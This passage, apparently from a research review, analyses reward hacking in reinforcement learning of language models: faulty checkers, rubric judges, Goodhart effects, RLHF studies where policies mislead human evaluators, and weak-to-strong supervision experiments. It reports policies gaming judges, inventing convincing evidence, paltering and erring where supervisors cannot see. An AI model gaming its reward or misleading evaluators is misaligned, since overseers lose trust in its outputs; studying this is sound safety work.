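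The difference arises because each problem where the reward model accepts a wrong answer pushes that answer's probability up, and each problem where it rejects the answer pushes the probability down. The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the margin of error, and one of the ten runs accounts for much of it. But when the learning rate was tripled, the shared error became more common in all ten runs. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

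If this carries over to large models, a reward model error that works on many prompts, such as rewarding an authoritative tone, is more dangerous than one that lets a single arithmetic slip pass. This difference also affects which errors a developer should fix first, because two ways of patching the checker removed the same number of errors but led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

#### When training favors hacks over correct answers

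Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a general condition for accepted wrong answers, or hacks, to gain on correct ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For correct answers (G), hacks (H) and rejected answers (N), let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log of each group's total probability. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make that group more likely. With very small training steps, q grows exactly when

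(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term, called leakage, is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. The second, hack bias, is never negative and increases with q. For example, if the leakage is −0.2 and the squared length is 1, hacks become more common relative to correct answers when they make up more than 20% of accepted answers, and less common when they make up less. Hacks can therefore reinforce themselves once they are common enough.

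A growing share of hacks doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because the judge may also be accepting more answers overall. If p is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, accuracy falls when

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the loss from replacing correct answers with hacks, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance. In a simulation, accuracy rose when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

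Moya and colleagues then tried a language model with half a billion parameters on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the model had imitated a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

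None of these experiments varied the policy's capability, but the condition suggests that greater capability should make a policy safer if it lowers the initial share of hacks. Greater capability could also make the policy less safe by increasing leakage, if the same skills help with both correct answers and hacks, as fluent explanation might.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. The prompts, answers, verdicts and weights would look the same in either case, so the developer needs some outside information about correctness.

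### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a measure can break its relationship with the goal. A more capable policy wouldn't necessarily worsen all four.

**Regressional** effects occur whenever the proxy is true quality plus noise. Selecting the highest scores then also selects answers whose noise happened to be favorable. If quality X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed, an answer with proxy score x̂ has an expected quality of

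E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. If a stronger policy's answers have a quarter of the variance in quality and the same noise, the fraction of the lead that reflects quality drops from 1/2 to 1/5, and an answer with the same 2-point lead is only 0.4 points better than average. The stronger policy gains less from optimization even though the reward model's errors are no larger, which may partly explain why larger policies gained less in the experiments of Gao's and Hou's teams.

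With normally distributed errors, expected quality keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the errors have a long-tailed distribution, optimizing the proxy hard enough can reduce true quality.

**Extremal** effects occur when optimization reaches answers unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. For example, a reward model trained on short answers may learn that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes these effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases. Gao and colleagues suspected that extremal effects account for most of β, the coefficient that makes their gold curves bend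 downward. A stronger policy could encounter these effects earlier if the reward model was trained on a weaker model's answers, since even the stronger policy's ordinary answers may differ from those in the training data.

**Causal** effects occur when someone changes the measure without changing the quality it normally indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, if careful answers contain more citations, a reward model may learn to reward citations. A policy that adds irrelevant ones then raises its score without improving its answer. This may be easier for a stronger policy, which can probably imitate the signs of careful work without doing the work.

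**Adversarial** effects involve another agent that responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Reinforcement learning can produce similar behavior in a policy with no hidden goal. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy impersonated its judge because training had rewarded it for doing so. In a more worrying case, an agent with its own goals anticipates how the judge will evaluate it and acts accordingly. This probably depends most directly on capability, because the agent must predict the judge's verdicts.

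*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal argument that capability is dangerous in the extreme case. If an agent knows its environment and perfectly optimizes a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes, then under the paper's conditions the result is catastrophic unless the measure contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Random or simple behavior is safe because it takes competence to cause great harm. The paper also proves that limiting capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes. Perfect optimization corresponds to removing the penalty in the three-answer example, where any policy that can produce a persuasive error then fails. The theorem does not imply that harm increases steadily from one ordinary policy to a somewhat larger one.

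### Seven faulty checkers and an exact measure of quality

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares different kinds of checker errors on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A simulated access-control system allows or blocks requests according to rules about ten features, such as the user's role and whether the request contains credentials. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy explains each decision.

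Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the program can try them all and find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. An explanation's true score is its faithfulness, which combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites).

The policy started with a true score of 0.731. The researchers trained it for 150 steps against the exact checker or one of seven kinds of faulty checker. Two scores in the last column come from two runs.

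| Checker | Fault | Tends to | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | – | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | Overrate | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Has no precision term | Overrate | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the stated decision but not the reasons | Overrate | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | Overrate | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
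| Noise, 5% | Misreads features at random | Underrate | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads features at random | Underrate | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads features at random | Underrate | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | Underrate | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | A model identifies the cited features | Underrate | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It doesn't penalize irrelevant citations, so the policy learned to cite almost every feature. The policy's proxy score reached 0.940 on held-out requests while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and received a perfect proxy score but a true score of 0.55. With the recall-only checker, the policy also added irrelevant citations, with a proxy score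 of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

#### Selection error

Selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. It can be measured before training, using sample explanations with known true scores. Rankings matter because, under GRPO and similar methods, an error that shifts every score equally has no effect. The checker with outdated rules gave scores more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, but its rankings were nearly right and training against it did little or no harm. The language model judge initially overrated the policy's explanations (0.884, against a true score of 0.731), and training against it was also harmless.

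The outcome-only checker had the worst rankings but didn't do the most damage. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and earned full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, every explanation in the group got the same score, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

#### Why overrating can do more damage than underrating

Training can move a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model underrates some good answers, the policy can still earn reward from the others. In the three-answer example, training with no scoring errors would raise the weak policy's accuracy from 30% to 90%. If the reward model scored half of the policy's correct answers 2 points too low, accuracy would still reach 81%. Scoring only 1% of the policy's answers 2 points too high, as in the original example, limits accuracy to 56%.

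Arunkumar and colleagues summarized their runs with the formula

damage ≈ b · s · u,

where damage is the loss in true score compared with exact training, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that actually updated the policy. They estimated b as 1.81 for checkers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate, a ratio of about 2.3.

The ratio depends on including u. Fitting the same 13 runs to selection error alone reverses the order, with slopes of about 0.60 for overrating and 0.76 for underrating. One sufficiency run and one run with 15% noise had similar selection errors and similar damage (0.204 and 0.193), but the sufficiency run updated the policy on only 55% of its steps. Overrating therefore did more damage per update, but not necessarily more in total.

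Other studies disagree about which kind of random error does more harm. *Checking the Checkers* describes a code-generation experiment in which wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them, while Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of grade-school mathematics that found the opposite. The argument that overrating is worse is strongest when the policy can learn to trigger overrating.

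A replication used different software, a second model family and different starting points. The sufficiency checker did some damage in all ten new runs that used it, but much less than before (0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218). Overrating again did more damage per update, by a factor of 3.2, but the interval was wide (1.0 to 10.5).

One of these comparisons varied the policy's competence. A Phi-3.5-mini policy showed almost no damage from the sufficiency checker (0.017) when it started from weak initial training. With stronger initial training and nothing else changed, the damage was 0.087. Training the weaker version for twice as long didn't lead it to exploit the checker. But a stronger starting point didn't increase the damage for the Qwen policy. Some competence may be necessary to exploit this checker, but these results don't show that more competence always leads to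 more exploitation.

### Why a reward model can teach one policy well and another badly

A reward model affects training only through differences between the scores of answers that the policy gives. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. If a judge accepts a fraction *a* of the answers, the variance is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the judge accepts half of them but only 0.0475 when it accepts 95%.

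The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on training time is ten times as long. The bound applies to raising true quality as well as the proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is. Training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

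The same reward model can therefore be good for one policy and bad for another. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. A policy with the opposite habits will learn faster from the second. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the two policies start with the same average quality.

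The researchers used a high-quality reward model as the ground truth and trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters on various proxies. One proxy ranked every pair of answers correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a reward variance of only 0.111. Another ranked just 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630, and it improved true quality much faster. In the first two epochs (passes through the prompts), a proxy even worked better than the ground truth itself, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training on a proxy, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

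Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies on four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest improvement in true quality.

High reward variance makes training fast, whether training makes the policy better or worse. In the three-answer example, the initial reward variance is 0.24 for the weak policy, 0.36 for the strong policy with many persuasive errors and 0.13 for the strong policy with few. Training ruins the strong policy with many persuasive errors, and much of that policy's variance comes from answers the reward model overrates.

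Low variance may also partly explain why Hou and colleagues' larger policies gained less. Before training, a developer can check for low variance and overrated answers by scoring a sample of the policy's own answers, then seeing how widely the scores vary and whether the best-scoring answers are really better. Accuracy on other models' answers is a poor substitute for this check. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on a standard dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

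## Do strong policies find errors that weak labelers never flagged?

Policies learn to exploit errors that their judges and labelers fail to flag, but no experiment has clearly shown that stronger policies do this more. In the most direct test, policies of three sizes gained undeserved credit from a weak judge at about the same rate. A more careful judge could probably have caught most of the errors in these studies. There is much less evidence about errors that a labeler couldn't recognize at all.

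### Why held-out accuracy misses the labelers' errors

A labeler may overlook an error that they could have caught with more time or care, but other errors are beyond the labeler's ability. For example, someone who doesn't know a programming library may be unable to tell that a program misuses it, however long they look. To find errors like this, a developer needs someone who knows more, or a test that doesn't depend on the labeler's judgment.

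Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons. If the same labelers judged those comparisons too, the check can't reveal errors that the labelers consistently miss. Suppose the labelers prefer the worse response in 50 of 1,000 held-out pairs because of an error they always miss. A reward model that copies the labelers perfectly scores 100% despite being wrong about those 50 pairs, while one that judges every pair correctly scores 95%. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will therefore choose the one that misses the same error as the labelers. This happens whether the labelers missed the error because they were in a hurry or because they didn't know enough.

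When labelers miss an error only some of the time, their labels contradict each other, which lowers the reward model's held-out accuracy. But the developer can't tell from the accuracy whether the reward model or the labels are wrong.

Correct test labels solve this problem, but average accuracy can still be misleading. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared judges' verdicts with those of a program that checks answers. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept certain junk answers, which an untrained policy writes too rarely to affect its average accuracy.

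### Rubric rewards and a panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for unflagged errors by having stronger judges grade the answers that a weaker judge had rewarded. Their policies answered questions in medicine and science, and each question came with a rubric. A typical criterion is that the answer lists at least three symptoms of a disease. The training judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it accepts:

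R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. (The general formula also gives credit for avoiding listed faults.)

The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of criteria in both fields.

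The weak judge wrongly accepted about 10% of all medical criteria. The untrained policy met less than a third of the criteria, so roughly three in ten of the credits the judge gave it were probably undeserved.

#### The exploitation rate

The researchers measured exploitation by comparing each checkpoint with the one 25 training steps earlier. For each criterion, N is 1 if the training judge accepts it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

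exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

with the sums running over all criteria and test questions. If the judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A single panel member who accepts a criterion is enough to keep it from counting as exploitation, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
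|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the panel gave no credit for about two thirds of what the medical policy was learning by the end. The policy was still better than before training. Its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. Under the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

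The panel isn't clearly a better grader than the strong training judge. The researchers compared all the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. Some of the 15–21% of credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The increase under the weak judge is harder to explain by panel mistakes, because the same panel graded every checkpoint.

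The weak judge scored only about four points below the others on this measure. A developer who saw only those scores would hardly have expected the exploitation rate to differ so much.

#### How the judges went wrong

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted them into three types. In 36% of cases, the answer supplied only some of the things the criterion required. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, for instance by inferring it from context. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the specific point the criterion required.

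The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the three types appeared in nearly the same proportions under both, and those proportions barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more and more instances of the same few weaknesses rather than new ones.

All three types look like careless grading, which would make them overlooked errors, but the analysis could not have shown anything else. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each mistake and was told to describe only its logical structure, leaving out all medical or scientific content. A judge that confused two drugs through ignorance could therefore get the same explanation as one that misread the answer.

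#### Three policy sizes

The researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The weak judge's final rewards were similar for the three policies, but the panel's were higher for the larger ones. The proxy–gold gap was therefore smaller for larger policies, even though a similar share of their new credits was undeserved.

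Larger policies didn't consistently peak sooner either. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one, and step 400, the end of its run, for the 32-billion one. Each size had only one run, so small differences between these peaks mean little. The study also didn't measure how well the policies and the weak judge could answer the medical questions themselves, so even the largest policy may not have been more capable than its judge.

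Policy size may have made little difference because incomplete or vague answers are easy to write. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it. Most of the exploits spread quickly once the policy discovered them, but one that required a strict output format spread slowly. When the researchers asked the model for each pattern before this training, it produced the strict format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A more capable policy might have learned the format exploit faster, but this is a guess, because the experiment used only one policy.

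#### Detecting exploitation without a panel

A developer who has only the weak judge can't calculate the exploitation rate. For this situation, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

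Δ is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would if it saw it. In each of the four main runs, Δ closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak judge's reward peaked only at or near the end of training, so it gave no warning. But Δ depends on the rubric, so there is no reason to expect it to detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

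### Faults that nobody asked the judge to look for

Those omitted faults mattered a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions, but without them the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The ratings without rubrics used a scale from 1 to 7:

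| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or other faults. As the policy learned to include more, its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the share of "include this" criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell slightly.

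Training under a better judge reduced the drop in the overall score but didn't prevent it. In separate ratings by GPT-5.4, the score fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak judge and by 0.95 points after training under the strong one.

The preference for the untrained model may partly reflect how the judging instructions treated long answers. The instructions for judging without rubrics said that a long answer with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. They also tied the factual correctness score to the number of false claims, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false. This seems to be roughly what happened, since answers that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. Even so, a patient given the longer answers would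 have to read nearly three times as much text and would encounter more false statements.

The same judge models recognized the faults once they had different instructions, so their ability wasn't the problem. Simply replacing the training judge with a more capable one would have left much of the problem in place.

### Evidence from human evaluators

Earlier work asked whether training also teaches policies to fool people. In the best-known study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program.

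For the reading task, the study used either a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments or one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the study's evaluators, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then recruited 35 people to evaluate the reading answers and 10 students to evaluate the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the story or run the program on their own test cases. A false positive is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

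| Task and reward | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators also approved more answers overall, although the models were barely more accurate. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often in its arguments. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

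People could have caught most of these errors under better conditions. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people without a time limit, and the stories were too long to read in three minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

#### The dispute over the reading experiment

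Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the study's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the correct answer for 86–88% of the questions. A policy can still learn to be persuasive under these conditions, even though it can't learn to be right. When they ran the original code themselves, about 98% of the trained policy's answers were the same letter.

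Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but probably doesn't fully explain the original reward hacking.

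Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately because real supervisors often can't check a long document, which is a reasonable constraint to simulate. But the policy in their experiment had nearly as little information as the reward model, so the experiment didn't test whether a well-informed policy can mislead a poorly informed judge. The repeat didn't test this either, since it gave the story to both or cut it for both. The most relevant experiment would have given the full story to the policy and withheld it from the judge.

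The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained only one of the three policies. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs had a strict length limit, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These flaws are less severe than those in the reading task, so the programming result is probably more reliable. Still, none of the increases in false positives is a good estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

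Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found further signs of this. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the highest rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, unverified claims became 56% more common, and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements) became 58% more common. Misleading language increased along with approval, but these figures don't measure how often people believed it.

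#### Errors in data rated "flawless"

Labels can contain many errors even when the labelers are experienced and have plenty of time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique answers. They ran this critic on ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. This uncovered hundreds of errors.

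A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic also selected which answers people looked at again, so the difference between 24% and 6% isn't purely the benefit of seeing a critique. Both figures show that the original labels contained errors that people could recognize.

In a separate test, the researchers planted bugs in programs. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer of the bugs than the critic did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked knowledge of particular subjects or because some bugs were difficult. If so, the contractors missed some bugs that were beyond their ability, but overlooked more that they could have found.

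A critic can't show how common the second kind is, because the 24% includes only problems that the reviewer accepted after reading about them. If a critique correctly identified an error that the reviewer couldn't understand, the reviewer might have dismissed it as a false alarm. The critic also raised many real false alarms, inventing bugs more often than people did.

McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the corrected labels. They assumed that better labels would lead to a better policy, but noted that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. Critiques may help partly because they give the case against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI system that was right half the time. They trusted wrong answers much more often when the explanation only supported the answer than when it gave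 the answer's merits and faults.

### Do strong students exploit what weak teachers don't know?

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried to directly measure errors beyond a supervisor's knowledge. They used weak language models as teachers and stronger ones as students. They trained each teacher on 4,000 correctly labeled pairs of responses to pick the harmless one. The teacher then labeled another 4,000 pairs, and they trained the student on those labels.

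The researchers also gave the student a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In the "explicit" version, the student received an extra reward during training whenever it favored the harmful response. In the "implicit" version, it also trained on examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. Some conflict is realistic and will cause some mistakes. The researchers wanted to know whether these mistakes occur where the teacher could notice them.

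They considered a test case "known" to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gave the harmless response a probability of at least 0.75. A new mistake is a case that the student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. The deception score is

(new mistakes on cases that the student knows and the teacher doesn't) / (all new mistakes).

In the first experiments, with GPT-2 and OPT models, the scores were mostly around or above 0.2 and sometimes above 0.5. They were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger teachers. Further experiments with newer models of up to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

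#### A simpler explanation

Yang and colleagues suggest that the student learns where the teacher's knowledge ends and prefers to misbehave beyond that point. But the explicit version of the training loss can produce this result without the student learning anything about the teacher. Let s be the student's probability for the harmless response and t the teacher's. When s is below 0.5, the conflicting goal is active and the loss is

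−t log s − (1 − t) log(1 − s) − 0.5 log(1 − s).

The first two terms pull s toward t, and the last term pulls it toward the harmful response. The factor of 0.5 is the strength of the conflict in the main experiments. The loss is smallest at s = t/1.5, which is below 0.5 only if t is below 0.75.

A student that fits each example separately can get stuck on the harmful side only where t is below 0.75, which is exactly where the researchers say the teacher doesn't know the answer. Where the teacher is more confident, its label outweighs the conflicting goal. The way the loss combines the two goals would therefore confine all the new mistakes to the teacher's unknown area.

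This also predicts that the score will rise with the student's strength. If every new mistake falls where the teacher is unsure, the score is the share of those cases that the student can get right, and a stronger student can get more of them right.

Yang and colleagues considered a version of this objection. They compared the deception score with the share of all test cases that the student knew and the teacher didn't. The score grew faster, so they concluded that stronger models are probably more inclined to deceive. But the score would also grow faster under the simpler explanation. Suppose the teacher is unsure about half of the test cases and the new mistakes are spread evenly among them. If the cases in that half that the student knows make up 20% of all test cases, the score is 40%. If a stronger student's make up 35%, the score is 70%. The share has grown by 15 points and the score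 by 30, though the stronger student is no more inclined to deceive.

The algebra can't fully explain the pattern. Real students don't fit each example separately, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other confidence thresholds and when students saw only which response the teacher preferred, without any probabilities. The teacher's labels are presumably less reliable where the teacher is unsure, so the student may learn those cases less firmly, and a conflicting goal could then change the student's answers more easily.

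The researchers also trained students only on labels that were correct and confident, which didn't lower the score. They took this as a sign that the student has some deeper way of inferring what the teacher doesn't know. But this training also gave the student no examples from the area the teacher doesn't know, so its behavior there may have been especially easy to change. Adding a teacher of intermediate strength between the weak teacher and the student did lower the score somewhat.

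#### Is this deception?

"Deception" suggests that the student knows what the teacher would want and hides its behavior. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the student does either. The teacher labels the data once and never inspects the student's answers, so nothing in the experiment rewards the student for avoiding detection. In the first set of experiments, the student only scores pairs of responses and doesn't write any itself.

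"Deception" can also be used more broadly. *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* distinguishes strategic deception from misleading behavior that training produces without the system being aware of it, and argues that both are important. Yang's students might fit the second description if a supervisor came to trust them after checking only familiar cases. Put more plainly, more of a strong student's mistakes occur where its teacher can't see them, which is a problem for supervision even if the student has no strategy.

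The deception score is also the share of a student's new mistakes that fall in the hidden area, not the number. A weak student that makes 100 new mistakes, 30 of them in the hidden area, would score 0.3. A strong student that makes 40 new mistakes, 20 of them in the hidden area, would score 0.5 despite making fewer hidden mistakes. Yang and colleagues' results are evidence that supervisors will notice a smaller proportion of a stronger model's mistakes, but not necessarily that they will miss a larger number.

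### Varying the policy while keeping the same human labelers

None of the studies above, and few others, train policies of different ability on labels from the same people and then check how often each policy fools them. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators but only 7-billion-parameter policies, and acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the policy, as did the other tests of policy size, but used models as judges. Yang and colleagues varied both the teacher and the student, but both were models.

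An experiment with people would be expensive because each policy needs its own evaluations before and after training. It would also need correct answers from a source other than the labelers. Giving some evaluators much more time would help separate errors that labelers overlooked from errors they didn't know enough to recognize. If the extra time removed most of the false positives, the labelers had mainly overlooked errors they could recognize. If some false positives remained, and these became more common as policies grew stronger, they would be the first direct evidence that stronger policies exploit what their labelers don't know.

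## Do KL penalties keep a strong policy from exploiting a weak reward model?

A KL penalty can stop training before the policy collapses, but it applies equally to answers that are better and answers that only score better. Its protection depends on how often the reference policy already writes answers that the reward model overrates. A strong policy that starts with many convincing mistakes can exploit them with little KL divergence. Penalizing rare answers more heavily or keeping the policy close to the reward model's training data has worked better in some tests, but the tests with language models didn't compare policies of different sizes.

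### What the penalty limits

Making any kind of answer more common costs a minimum amount of KL. If overrated answers make up a share *a* of the reference policy's answers and a share *b* after training, the KL divergence is at least

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log[ (1 − b)/(1 − a) ].

The cost of reaching a point where half of all answers are overrated therefore depends heavily on the starting share:

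| Overrated answers before training | Minimum KL to reach 50% (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.76 |
| 1% | 1.61 |
| 10% | 0.51 |

Keeping a policy within 1 nat rules out this outcome if overrated answers start at 1%, but not if they start at 10%. This is why the same penalty improved one strong policy and ruined the other in the earlier three-answer example. A much smaller KL limit would reduce the damage but also the benefit, because shifting toward better answers increases KL too. By the same formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 90% takes at least 0.23 nats.

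Experimental results are also discouraging. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than early stopping, and none of the penalty strengths Liu and colleagues tried stopped the policy from hacking a non-reasoning judge.

If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, a KL penalty can lower accuracy. A strong penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, where the wrong answer was different for each problem, a strong penalty undid the improvement in this mix, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

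### How much KL a preference dataset can support

Aouad and colleagues derived a size for the KL budget from the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

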